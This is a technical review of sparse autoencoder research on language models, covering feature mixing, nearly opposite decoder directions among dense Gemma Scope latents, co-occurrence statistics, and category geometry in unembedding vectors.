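An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still mix the features together if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used five features at right angles to one another in a 20-dimensional space. Each was active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. Feature 0 had a correlation of −0.4 with each of the other four, which were not correlated with one another.

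With an average of two active latents per input, the SAE recovered all five features. With an average of 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a negative component of feature 0 but no component of each other's features. This second SAE started at the correct solution, so training must have moved it away. Stronger negative correlations produced larger negative components, and uncorrelated features did not mix.

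These experiments are better evidence than the accompanying proof, which covers SAEs without biases and yields only positive components, even for independent features. The proof may yield no negative components because it leaves out biases, since the negative component in the single-latent example corrects a bias that is too high.

This kind of mixing can imitate the geometry of exclusive packing. Suppose the latents for features 1 and 2 have the directions f₁ − 0.3 f₀ and f₂ − 0.3 f₀, and the latent for feature 0 is correct. The first two latents then each have a cosine similarity of −0.29 with the third, and 0.08 with each other. Anti-correlated features appear to point away from each other, although all the true directions are at right angles. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, a similarity of −0.29 would be far outside the range expected by chance.

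Squared error, the usual measure of quality, doesn't reveal the problem. With 50 planted features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE limited to five active latents had an error of 2.73. A dictionary containing the true directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so training favors the wrong dictionary.

Too many active latents also led to mixing, which may partly explain the problems in Bal's degraded SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right number for one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B is around 200 to 250, but most public SAEs they looked at use fewer than 100. The estimate is based partly on how well the latents detect known concepts, and the best value is not sharply defined. Still, the gap suggests that many published decoder directions contain negative components of this kind.

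### Which features an SAE finds

The right settings alone don't guarantee the clean recoveries seen in these small tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed 3,200 features in random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They matched each SAE to the data, giving it 3,200 latents with an average of 20 active. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only three features but still explained about two thirds of the variance.

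When the features had more realistic, unequal frequencies, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of them and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly concludes from theory and synthetic data that SAEs generally recover all features only when the features are extremely sparse.

This is a problem for finding antipodal pairs, because an SAE has to recover both features in a pair. Exclusion should favor opposite directions most when at least one of the features is frequent, but the other may well be rare. The SAE would then find the frequent feature and miss the rare one.

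*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features belong to groups of siblings, such as "dog" and "bird" under "animal", and siblings never occur together. The best SAEs detected the planted features with an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.97.

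Siblings in this benchmark never occur together, but their directions are close to right angles, so the benchmark could serve as a control for studies of language models. If an SAE trained on it gave siblings opposed decoder directions, that geometry would come from the SAE. The benchmark's own score for matching directions doesn't help detect this because, like Bal's, it ignores the sign.

Interpretable latents don't guarantee meaningful angles either, since an SAE's latents can seem to make sense even when the angles between them are mostly random. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping some parts of the SAEs at or near random starting values. In some, the decoder directions were entirely random, and in others they had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random direction. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared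 with 0.90 for normal ones.

### Reading a decoder angle

A moderately negative cosine similarity between two decoder directions, such as −0.1 or −0.3, could come from the model or from mixing in the SAE. Retraining the SAE with more latents, or with more of them active, would help separate the two explanations, because mixing should shrink as the settings improve.

Mixing is a much less likely explanation for a similarity near −1. If the true directions are at right angles and only one latent is mixed, a similarity of −0.9 requires that latent to include the other feature with a coefficient about −2.1 times that of its own feature. If both latents are mixed equally, the ratio is −0.63 for each. Latents that distorted would hardly represent their features. Two nearly opposite decoder directions are therefore good evidence that the activations extend both ways along a line, provided both latents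 fire often.

They don't show whether the two ends of the line correspond to separate features, combinations of features, or the two signs of one variable. An SAE with signed latents could represent the line with one latent, but that alone wouldn't show which of these is correct.

Finding no opposite decoder directions is harder to interpret. The model may have no antipodal pairs, which seems likely when many features share each dimension, or the SAE may have found only one member of each pair.

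## Opposite decoder directions found in language models

SAEs trained on language models contain pairs of latents with almost exactly opposite decoder directions. In toy models, such pairs form among sparse features. But in Gemma Scope, the SAE collection for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models, the pairs that researchers have examined most closely consist of latents that fire on a large share of tokens. This makes packing a doubtful but still possible explanation for them.

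### How far the angles are from chance

The activations of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.021. An SAE with 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs of decoder directions. With that many pairs, the most negative cosine similarity should be about −0.12 by chance alone, which is 5.7 standard deviations below zero.

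An informal 2025 study searched all pairs in two Gemma Scope SAEs of this size, trained on layers 10 and 20 of the model.

| | Random directions | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most opposed pair | −0.12 | −0.991 | −0.992 |
| Tenth most opposed pair | −0.11 | −0.920 | −0.959 |
| Most aligned pair | 0.12 | 0.923 | 0.924 |
| Tenth most aligned pair | 0.11 | 0.872 | 0.749 |

(Cosine similarity of decoder directions. The random column is an estimate.)

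Independent random directions understate how opposed two decoder directions can be by chance, because a language model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which crowds the decoder directions together. But even if all the decoder directions lay in the same 100 dimensions, the most opposed pair would only reach a cosine similarity of about −0.53 by chance.

Opposite latents also come in isolated pairs. No latent appears twice among the ten most opposed pairs at either layer, whereas one latent appears in three of the ten most aligned pairs at layer 10. We would expect this if each opposed pair takes up a single line.

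It also counts against the possibility that opposite directions come from a single feature with more than one dimension. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points spread around a circle. The SAEs covered the circle with 4, 8 or 24 latents, each firing on its own arc. If an even number of latents are equally spaced, each has an exact opposite that fires on the other side of the circle, even though the data contain only one two-dimensional feature.

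Each latent would then also have close neighbors. At layer 20, none of the twenty latents in the most opposed pairs appears among the ten most aligned pairs, so none has a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.749. That rules out circles covered evenly by nine or more latents, but circles with fewer latents are still possible.

### Do opposite meanings point in opposite directions?

The main purpose of the 2025 study was to test whether latents with opposite meanings have opposite directions. At each layer, it picked 20 pairs of antonyms from the latents' written labels. Where several latents had the same meaning, it compared every combination. The antonym pairs' average cosine similarity was close to that of 20 random pairs, for both encoder and decoder directions.

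The measure seems to work. When the study compared each latent's encoder and decoder directions, the averages were between 0.72 and 0.76.

This result is weak evidence about how models arrange exclusive features, because antonyms often occur together. A passage about happiness may well mention sadness, and the packing argument would then favor right angles. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that the model stores each pair of antonyms as the positive and negative values of one variable.

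A small steering trial suggests the same. While the model answered "How are you?", the study added or subtracted the decoder directions of two layer 20 latents, one for "happy" and one for "sad". It collected 20 answers per setting and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the change in mood.

| Change to the activations | Shifted toward happy | Shifted toward sad | No shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add happy | 7 | 0 | 10 |
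| Subtract sad | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| Add sad | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Subtract happy | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Add sad and subtract happy | 0 | 12 | 6 |

(Number of answers out of 20. The remaining answers changed mood partway.)

Subtracting "happy" mostly did nothing. If the two latents were opposite ends of one line, it would have had the same effect as adding "sad", apart from its strength. Combining the two changes had the largest effect, but this may be partly because the combined vector is longer than either part if the directions are roughly at right angles. These comparisons are imprecise because they use one prompt and only 20 answers per setting.

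### Labels that don't describe the latents

The study also found that the labels of the most opposed pairs were usually unrelated. In the most opposed pair at layer 20, one latent was labeled "the beginning of a text or important markers in a document" and the other had a label about technical jargon and programming. Taken at face value, this looks like packing, since saving space alone gives a network no reason to pair related features.

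However, language models wrote these labels, and the labels describe the latents poorly. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes data on SAE latents, lists four machine-written labels for the first latent in that pair, number 6631: the one about beginnings of texts, "proper nouns", "Code snippets or technical instructions" and "The Future". The latent fires on 48.8% of tokens, so it can't be specific to any of these.

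The study also appears to have taken its layer-10 labels from layer 20 by mistake. It labels latent 7357, one of the most opposed pair at layer 10, as being about measurements and quantities. Neuronpedia gives exactly this label to latent 7357 of layer 20, an unrelated latent in a different SAE. The study's label for latent 674, about cooking and recipes, also matches Neuronpedia's label for latent 674 of layer 20. If the study chose its layer-10 antonyms from the same list, they were effectively random pairs, and only the layer-20 result is informative.

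*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found a link between angle and meaning, whereas the antonym study found none. The average similarity between the labels of two latents rises steadily with the cosine similarity of their decoder directions (rank correlation 0.42). The two findings are compatible, because if the trend continues to negative cosine similarities, the most opposed latents should have the least similar labels.

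### The most opposed latents fire very often

The antonym study did not report how often its latents fire. Neuronpedia does, based on a sample that *ConceptViz* (2025) describes as 36,864 text segments of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. Its figures for five latents from the four most opposed pairs at layer 20 show that all five are dense, meaning they fire on more than 10% of tokens.

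| Cosine similarity of the pair | Latent | Share of tokens on which it fires |
|---|---|---|
| −0.992 | 6631 | 48.8% |
| −0.990 | 5052 | 10.3% |
| −0.975 | 743 | 25.7% |
| −0.975 | 6793 | 13.6% |
| −0.974 | 1530 | 16.3% |

(Firing rates from Neuronpedia.)

According to Neuronpedia, about 71 of this SAE's 16,384 latents are active per token, so the average latent fires on 0.43% of tokens. At that average, at most 710 latents could fire on more than 10% of tokens. If opposition were unrelated to firing rate, the chance of picking five latents this dense at random would be less than one in a million.

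The five latents are only a quarter of those in the ten most opposed pairs at layer 20, and none come from layer 10. Most of the others are probably dense too, but this has not been checked.

Latents 743 and 6793 are the only pair in the table with figures for both latents. Latent 743 raises the scores of rare tokens such as "ArrowToggle" and lowers those of commas and common words such as "in". According to Neuronpedia, latent 6793 does almost the reverse. Eight of the ten tokens whose scores latent 743 raises most are among the ten whose scores latent 6793 lowers most. This reversal follows from the opposite decoder directions, so it isn't separate evidence about what the latents mean.

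### The antipodality score

A much larger study explains why opposite directions and high firing rates go together. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, wanted to know whether dense latents are a defect of SAE training or represent something real in the model. They noticed that many dense latents had a nearly opposite partner, and they defined an antipodality score to measure this:

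sᵢ = maxⱼ≠ᵢ [ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) ]

Here eᵢ is the encoder direction of latent i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The score for latent i is the highest value it gets when paired with any other latent. If two latents have nearly opposite encoder directions and nearly opposite decoder directions, both cosines are close to −1 and their product is close to 1.

Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, because both of their cosines would be close to 1. Sun and colleagues found that scores close to 1 occurred only when both cosines were close to −1. For random directions in 2,304 dimensions, a latent's best partner among 16,384 would give a score below about 0.01.

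The score rose strongly with firing rate. Most dense latents had high scores, and most of those firing on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. A score above 0.9 requires both cosines to be below −0.9.

The main result comes from a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Sun and colleagues found the same trend in another Gemma Scope SAE from an earlier layer, and in TopK SAEs they trained on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. The trend therefore doesn't depend on one model or one way of choosing the active latents, but in all these SAEs, latents can't be negative.

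### Retraining without the dense directions

If dense latents came from a quirk of training, an SAE should learn them whatever directions the activations contain. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B:

1. They trained an SAE and identified its dense latents.
2. They removed the part of every activation vector that lay in the subspace spanned by those latents.
3. They trained a new SAE on what was left.
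4. For comparison, they removed the subspace of an equally large set of latents that were not dense, and trained a third SAE.

The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the comparison SAE still learned many. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents stabilized within roughly the first 100,000 training steps.

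This is good evidence that the activations contain a small set of directions along which something varies on a large share of tokens, but it doesn't show what varies. If the dense latents represented frequent, mutually exclusive features that the model had packed in opposite directions, removing their subspace would also have removed these latents. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some dense latents may be noisy sums of many sparse features, and that others may be mixtures of the model's true dense directions.

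### What the dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma Scope into six kinds, using an automated test for each.

| Kind | What the latents follow |
|---|---|
| Position | How far the token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, mainly in early layers |
| Context-binding | The current topic, mainly in middle layers |
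| Principal component | The direction in which the activations vary most |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which affect the model's confidence |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token, in the last layer |

These six kinds cover less than half of the dense latents, so any conclusion from them leaves out most of the population.

Several of the kinds are quantities rather than topics. For the position latents, the researchers measured how far each activation vector extended along the decoder direction, including negative values, and compared this with the distance from the last period, the last newline or the start of the input. They counted a latent as a position latent if the rank correlation was above 0.4 or below -0.4. Every token has a position in the text, and predicting where a sentence ends requires a rough estimate of how long it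 has been running, so it makes sense for this information to be present on every token.

The nullspace latents affect the output less directly, because they lie in directions that barely change the scores of individual next tokens. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents have a substantial part of their encoder direction in these directions, but they make up 40% of the dense latents. The combined activation of one antipodal pair closely followed the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty.

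When Sun and colleagues removed that pair's direction, the entropy fell. The effect was much smaller when they froze the model's final rescaling step, which brings every activation vector to a similar size. A large value along this direction probably makes the rescaling shrink everything else, which leaves the prediction less certain. Again, the pair seems to represent an amount of something rather than two topics that exclude each other.

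### Pairs whose meaning depends on the text

The context-binding pairs are harder to explain as packed features because neither latent in a pair has a fixed meaning. In one text, latent 7541 at layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while its opposite, latent 2009, fired on a search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference.

Sun and colleagues tested whether these directions influence what the model writes. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and noted the phrases on which each latent in a pair fired. The model then wrote three continuations: one unsteered, one steered toward the first latent and one steered toward the second. To steer, they removed the pair's subspace and added the chosen latent's direction at twice its strength in the text. Another language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the first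 latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

They then looked at the cases in which steering changed the verdict from one latent to the other, and counted how often the change was in the intended direction. For two of the pairs, this happened in 76.5% and 81.5% of those cases. We would expect about half if steering had no relation to the topics.

When the judge instead received phrases on which the same latents had fired in other texts, its verdicts were mostly unclear. Across eleven of the strongest pairs, between 53% and 80% of verdicts were unclear with these phrases, compared with between 2% and 5% with phrases from the same text.

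The second comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a continuation of a text about a casino will resemble other phrases from that text more than phrases about healthcare, regardless of the steering. But the first comparison shows that opposite directions can push the model toward two topics that have no fixed connection to those directions. Sun and colleagues suggest that the direction works like a register, where the model records which concept is currently active, but they can't rule out that each half has one fixed, very abstract meaning.

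If the register explanation is right, these pairs don't fit the pattern in the toy autoencoder. There, each end of a line always represents the same feature, and training puts two features on the same line based on how often they occur together across the whole dataset. "Casino facts" and "looking for a buyer" would share a line only within one text.

### Exclusion that comes from the geometry

The firing record doesn't show whether the dense pairs are exclusive features, because two latents that activate on opposite sides of one line will rarely fire together, whatever the line represents.

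Opposite decoder directions alone don't guarantee that two latents rarely activate together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two latents' decoder directions and the similarity of their activations can vary independently, even if the SAE reconstructs its input perfectly. Two latents can have the same decoder direction but activations with a similarity of zero, or decoder directions at right angles but identical activations.

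The encoder determines when a latent fires, and the dense pairs also have opposite encoder directions. Suppose latent i fires when t, the position of the activation vector along its encoder direction, is above some threshold. If latent j has exactly the opposite encoder direction, it fires when −t is above its own threshold. If both thresholds are positive, the two latents can't fire at the same time.

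Two latents still rarely fire together when their directions are not exactly opposite. If their encoder outputs are bell-shaped and have a correlation of −0.9, and each latent fires on the highest 30% of its own values, they would fire together on about 0.06% of tokens, compared with 9% if they were independent. This calculation doesn't assume that any features exclude each other in text. Opposite directions are therefore enough to produce exclusive firing in the dense pairs, whereas in the toy models exclusion in the data produces the opposite directions.

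Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out when an SAE splits a single variable into two latents, for activations that lie along one line and a penalty on the sum of the latents. With a weak penalty, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The SAE reconstructs each value x exactly, so the penalty is proportional to the average distance between x and the decoder bias.
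2. The point with the smallest average distance to a set of numbers is their median, so the bias moves to the median.
3. If more than half of the values equal the minimum, the median is also the minimum. All other values lie on one side of it, and one latent is enough.
4. Otherwise, there are values on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs two latents with opposite directions.

Each latent covers one side of the median, so neither can fire on more than half of all tokens. This fits Sun and colleagues' description of dense latents as firing on 10% to 50% of tokens. Latent 6631 fires on 48.8%, just under the limit. Dorrell also mentions that the pairs disappear in SAEs whose latents can take negative values.

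The proof doesn't cover JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, which limit their latents in other ways. It also shows only that one dense variable would produce such a pair, not that every dense pair comes from one variable.

### The missing sparse pairs

In the toy models with 400 independent features, antipodal pairs formed over a wide range of sparsity. If a language model arranged its sparse features the same way, we would expect high antipodality scores among latents that fire on a fraction of a percent of tokens. These latents make up most of the dictionary. The strong link between the score and firing rate suggests that few of them form antipodal pairs.

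If a language model represents two rare features in opposite directions along a line, an SAE should be able to show this. Neither feature is active on most tokens, so the median value along the line is zero, with values on both sides. By Dorrell's argument, the SAE should learn two opposite latents that each fire rarely.

Dorrell also tested data that form a cross in a plane, which matches the toy arrangement of two antipodal pairs at right angles. A dictionary with room for 30 latents used only four, one for each arm. Mutually exclusive categories are also stable in an optimal dictionary, whatever the angles between them, as long as at least half of the inputs contain none of them. So the SAE training objective does not favor breaking up such pairs.

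In practice, an SAE may miss the rarer feature in a pair, which could hide some sparse pairs in Gemma Scope. But the pattern in the scores would be misleading only if most of the sparse pairs were hidden this way, and that wouldn't explain why the dense pairs are so visible.

Few sparse features in language models form opposite pairs, although small toy models predicted that they would. Co-occurrence may still affect how a language model arranges its features. A model with more than twice as many features as dimensions can't fit them all into opposite pairs with one dimension per pair, so each feature may instead overlap slightly with many others.

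Exclusion helps most when at least one of the two features is common. The best candidate is a pair at layer 2. Latent 15089 fires on words that carry a lot of meaning, and latent 13092 fires on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". A token normally belongs to only one of these groups, so the model could have represented two exclusive features in opposite directions. It is equally possible that the model stores one number that is high for some kinds of words and low for others.

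The alphabet latents can be active together even though the next token can begin with only one letter. At layer 25, 21 of them each fire on more than 10% of tokens, so on average more than two are active at once. Several first letters are plausible while the model is still computing its prediction, and a model that is uncertain between two outcomes may need to represent both, even when they can't both happen. The latents also have a wide range of antipodality scores.

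## Firing statistics compared with decoder angles in language models

The search for opposite decoder directions mostly turned up dense latents. We can also test the packing argument by finding latents that never fire together and measuring the angles between their decoder directions. If a model takes advantage of exclusion, sparse features that never occur together should point away from each other more often than other features do. Researchers have done parts of this work. One complication is that an SAE can easily contain latents that never fire together but have similar directions.

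### Counting joint firings

Interference happens within a single activation vector, and a language model computes a separate vector for each token. Exclusion therefore matters for packing only if it holds token by token. For example, one latent might respond when the current token is "January" and another when it is "February". These latents should never fire together, because no token can be both names. But a text that mentions January is more likely than most to mention February, so counting by document would show the two latents as positively correlated.

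Seeing no joint firings of two latents is weak evidence that they fire together less often than chance, unless chance alone would have produced several. If we expect λ joint firings from two independent latents, the probability of seeing none is about e^(−λ), which is 5% at λ = 3. To expect three joint firings, we need 3/(p₁p₂) tokens, where p₁ and p₂ are the two firing rates.

An expected count of three joint firings is enough to test one pair chosen in advance, but a search through all pairs needs a higher expected count. If all 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 latents were independent and each had an expected count of 3, about 6.7 million would still show no joint firing. With an expected count of 19, fewer than one pair would, on average.

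| Firing rates of the two latents | Tokens for 3 expected joint firings | Tokens for 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 0.1% | 60,000 | 380,000 |
| 1% and 1% | 30,000 | 190,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.1% | 3 million | 19 million |
| 0.01% and 0.01% | 300 million | 1.9 billion |

These figures are too low for real text, because they treat every token as an independent draw. Nearby tokens share a topic, so latents tend to fire in bursts. If joint firings come in runs of five, there are only a fifth as many separate events, so we need five times as many tokens.

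The expected count can also be used to identify pairs that have no joint firings only because one latent is dead. Many SAEs contain dead latents, which never fire, so their expected count with any other latent is zero.

### Latents that share a text lie close together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison of firing statistics with decoder angles in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They used an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and ran 50,000 documents through the model. They divided each document into blocks of 256 tokens and counted two latents as occurring together if both fired anywhere in the same block.

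From these counts they computed a phi coefficient for every pair of latents and sorted the latents into two or three clusters, without using the decoder directions. With two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English cluster split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

They then tested whether the clusters matched the geometry in two ways:

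1. They clustered the latents again, this time by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and measured how much the two sets of clusters agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels.
2. They trained a classifier to predict a latent's cluster from its decoder direction. It beat a classifier trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

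The relationship in these numbers is certainly real but not necessarily strong, because with 16,000 latents even a modest tendency would be many standard deviations from chance. Li and colleagues also compared individual pairs and found that latents with more similar directions had higher phi coefficients. The effect was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12.

The study's blocks are too long to show much about exclusion at the token level. A latent that fires on a random 0.1% of tokens would fire in 23% of blocks, so two such latents could share thousands of blocks without ever firing on the same token. The same documents contain up to 51 million tokens, which would have been enough for a token-by-token search for exclusive pairs among latents that fire on more than about 0.06% of tokens.

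So the months could fit the result. Latents for January and February would share many blocks and have similar directions, even though they would never fire on the same token.

Li and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic had already seen clusters of related latents in two of their dictionaries, one of them trained on the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. The clusters appeared in plots made with UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points in a plane while trying to keep neighbors together. Such a plot can show that related latents have similar directions, but not which directions are opposite, because the distance between far-apart points has no reliable meaning.

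Li and colleagues contrast these neighborhoods with the nearly perpendicular directions in Elhage and colleagues' toy models but do not explain why the neighborhoods form. One possible explanation is the constructive interference that Prieto and colleagues later found in Wikipedia text, and mixing within the SAE may add to the effect.

### Exclusive latents with similar directions

An SAE can produce latents that never fire together but have similar directions in at least three ways. The simplest is feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one latent with several more specific ones. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* describes an idealized version in which a parent latent has strength z and decoder direction d. The larger SAE divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its own child latent, which fires with strength z on that group and doesn't fire on the others.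 All the children keep the direction d, so any two of them have a cosine similarity of 1 even though they never fire together.

The direction of each real sibling probably combines a shared part with a specific part. If the two parts have equal length and all the parts are at right angles to one another, the cosine similarity of two siblings is 1/2. Latents for individual months could look like this, with a shared "month" part and a separate part for each name.

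In that case the siblings would correspond to real features that exclude each other, and their directions would still be similar. The toy autoencoder would not learn this arrangement, but a language model can use separate reading vectors that are unaffected by the part the directions share.

The second way is tiling, in which each latent covers one stretch of a curve, as in the circle experiment by Michaud and colleagues. With 24 evenly spaced latents, neighbors have a cosine similarity of 0.97, and latents a quarter of the circle apart are at right angles. Latents whose stretches don't overlap never fire together, so one circle can contain exclusive pairs at almost every angle.

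Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of tiling in several Gemma Scope SAEs by finding each latent's nearest neighbor. The cosine similarities were much higher than for random directions, but few were extremely high. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.97. When the researchers examined these latents in an SAE with about 262,000 latents, they found that all the neighbors were dead and had not fired in more than 250 million tokens.

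Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a curve there, and one latent of each pair then died when the two got too close. These pairs are useless as a sample of exclusive latents, because a dead latent never fires and so never co-occurs with any other latent.

Tiling may also be less common than the circle suggests. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in length as well as direction, which they consider more realistic than a fixed length, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension. This is probably because the SAEs had learned one latent for the positive half of each axis and one for the negative half. A single two-dimensional feature would then produce two pairs of opposite latents.

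The third way, absorption, is the most misleading, because it makes features that always occur together look exclusive. Take a general feature, "animal", and a specific one, "dog". Every dog is an animal, so whenever "dog" is active, "animal" is too. The same paper that describes splitting gives a simple model of what an SAE can do with them:

1. The two features have perpendicular directions, f_animal and f_dog. When both are active, the value of "animal" is c times the value of "dog".
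2. An accurate SAE uses two latents on every dog. If "dog" has the value 1, their strengths add up to 1 + c.
3. The SAE can also switch the "animal" latent off on dogs and use a single latent with the direction f_dog + c · f_animal, scaled to length 1. It needs a strength of √(1 + c²), which is always less than 1 + c.

With c = 1, the total strength falls from 2 to 1.41 and the reconstruction is the same. A penalty on the strengths therefore favors absorption, and under TopK, absorption frees one of the k places. The "animal" latent now fires on every animal except dogs, so it never fires together with the "dog" latent. The cosine similarity of their decoder directions is c/√(1 + c²), or 0.71 when c = 1.

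The two features occur together constantly, and their directions are at right angles. A researcher who trusted the firing record would wrongly conclude that the features are exclusive and that the model gives them similar directions. A linear probe for "animal" would reveal the error, because it would still detect the feature on dogs.

### Why the angle doesn't determine the firing

In these examples, some pairs of exclusive latents point the same way, some at right angles and some in opposite directions. This fits the proof in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently. Activation similarity is the average product of the two latents' strengths, divided by the square root of the product of their mean squares. It is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their strengths are always proportional.

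The proof needs only two constructions. In the first, every activation is a positive multiple z of one direction g. Two latents share the decoder direction g, and one fires when z is at most 2 while the other fires when z is above 2. They reconstruct every activation exactly and never fire together. In the second, every activation is a multiple z of the sum of two perpendicular directions. Two latents, one for each direction, always fire together with strength z.

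The proof shows which arrangements are possible, but not which ones training tends to produce. It covers decoder similarities of 0 and 1, but not −1, where the sparsity penalty discourages joint firing. Features with opposite decoder directions therefore usually don't fire together, but features that never fire together needn't have opposite directions.

The paper also shows that the angle between two directions may be a poor guide to their effects on later layers. Suppose two latents have decoder directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If only the v component affects the rest of the model, the two latents push the output in opposite directions.

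Measuring the latents' effects on the output with the paper's causal similarity does not avoid this problem. Causal similarity compares the changes in output from removing each latent. If the output depends linearly on the activations, it equals the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine similarity of the two directions' effects. For latents that never fire together, the activation similarity is zero, so the causal similarity is zero whatever their directions are. A study of exclusive latents would have to use the cosine similarity of the effects alone.

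Measurements on trained SAEs confirm that the two kinds of similarity can differ widely, although the measurements compare latents from different dictionaries. The same paper trained five SAEs, with 64 latents each, on a very small model that writes children's stories, varying only the random starting weights. About 1% of latents had a counterpart in another SAE with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, while about 30% had a counterpart with an activation similarity that high.

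*Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a language-model latent that kept the same kind of top-activating text in three training runs, although its decoder direction in one run had cosine similarities of only 0.65 and 0.79 with its counterparts in the other two. Another latent, which responded to animal nouns, matched at 0.97. The same firing pattern can therefore come with noticeably different directions, though a single example can't show how common this is.

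### Finding latents by what they exclude

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, come closest to starting from features that exclude each other. They study how SAEs divide up concepts that vary along a curve or surface, such as dates, colors and temperatures. Latents should fire together if a few of them jointly span the whole concept, and exclude each other if each covers its own stretch. In SAEs trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found a mixture of the two, with many partly redundant latents per concept.

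To find latents that belong to the same concept, they fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each latent i has a state sᵢ of +1 if it fires and −1 if it doesn't, and the probability of a combination of states is proportional to

exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ)

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each latent fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two latents tend to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. A negative coupling means they tend to exclude each other.

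This is a much better measure of exclusion than a correlation, which stays close to zero for rare features even when the exclusion is perfect. For two latents on their own, the coupling works out to

J = ¼ · ln(p₁₁ p₀₀ / (p₁₀ p₀₁))

where p₁₁ is the probability that both fire, p₀₀ that neither does, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ that only one does. Suppose each latent fires on 1% of tokens and the two fire together a tenth as often as chance would predict. Their phi coefficient is −0.009, which looks like nothing. Their coupling is −0.58, and it would fall without limit as the joint firings disappeared.

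Bhalla and colleagues then compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colors, days of the week and temperature. The three groups separated most clearly under Ising couplings and under a measure based on how often one latent fires when another does. Decoder cosine similarity and ordinary correlation failed to recover the groups.

Latents for the same concept seem to have directions that are neither especially close nor especially opposed, since either pattern would probably have made the groups clear in the cosine similarities. Nine latents are far too few to settle the question, and Bhalla and colleagues chose them for their concepts, not because they had been verified to exclude one another.

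The study also qualifies the result from Li and colleagues. Latents that fire together over whole texts tend to have similar directions, but at the scale of a single concept, the directions may not even show which latents belong together.

### Categories in the output layer

Unembedding vectors, like SAEs, provide directions. A language model has one for each token in its vocabulary, and it compares that vector with its final activation vector to score the token as the next one. Only one token can come next, so these vectors represent mutually exclusive outcomes. In image classifiers, the vectors for mutually exclusive classes form a regular simplex.

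In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) built a vector for each concept from the unembedding vectors of the language model Gemma-2B, using a large database of English words to decide which words belong to which concept. They report that the vectors for categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form simplices, and that subtracting a general concept's vector from a more specific one's, such as mammal minus animal, gives a vector at right angles to the general concept's.

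"Simplex" has a weaker meaning here than in the image classifiers. In the general sense, four points form a simplex if they don't all lie in one plane. They don't have to be equally far apart, and no pair needs a negative cosine similarity.

Random vectors with enough dimensions satisfy this condition almost automatically, and critics soon raised the point. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* repeated the tests on material that should have failed them:

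- Categories made of about a hundred unrelated objects each also formed simplices.
- "Joy" and "sadness" showed the same right angles as the animal categories, although the critics expected opposite emotions to point in different directions.
- Animal categories formed the same shapes in an untrained model with random unembedding vectors.

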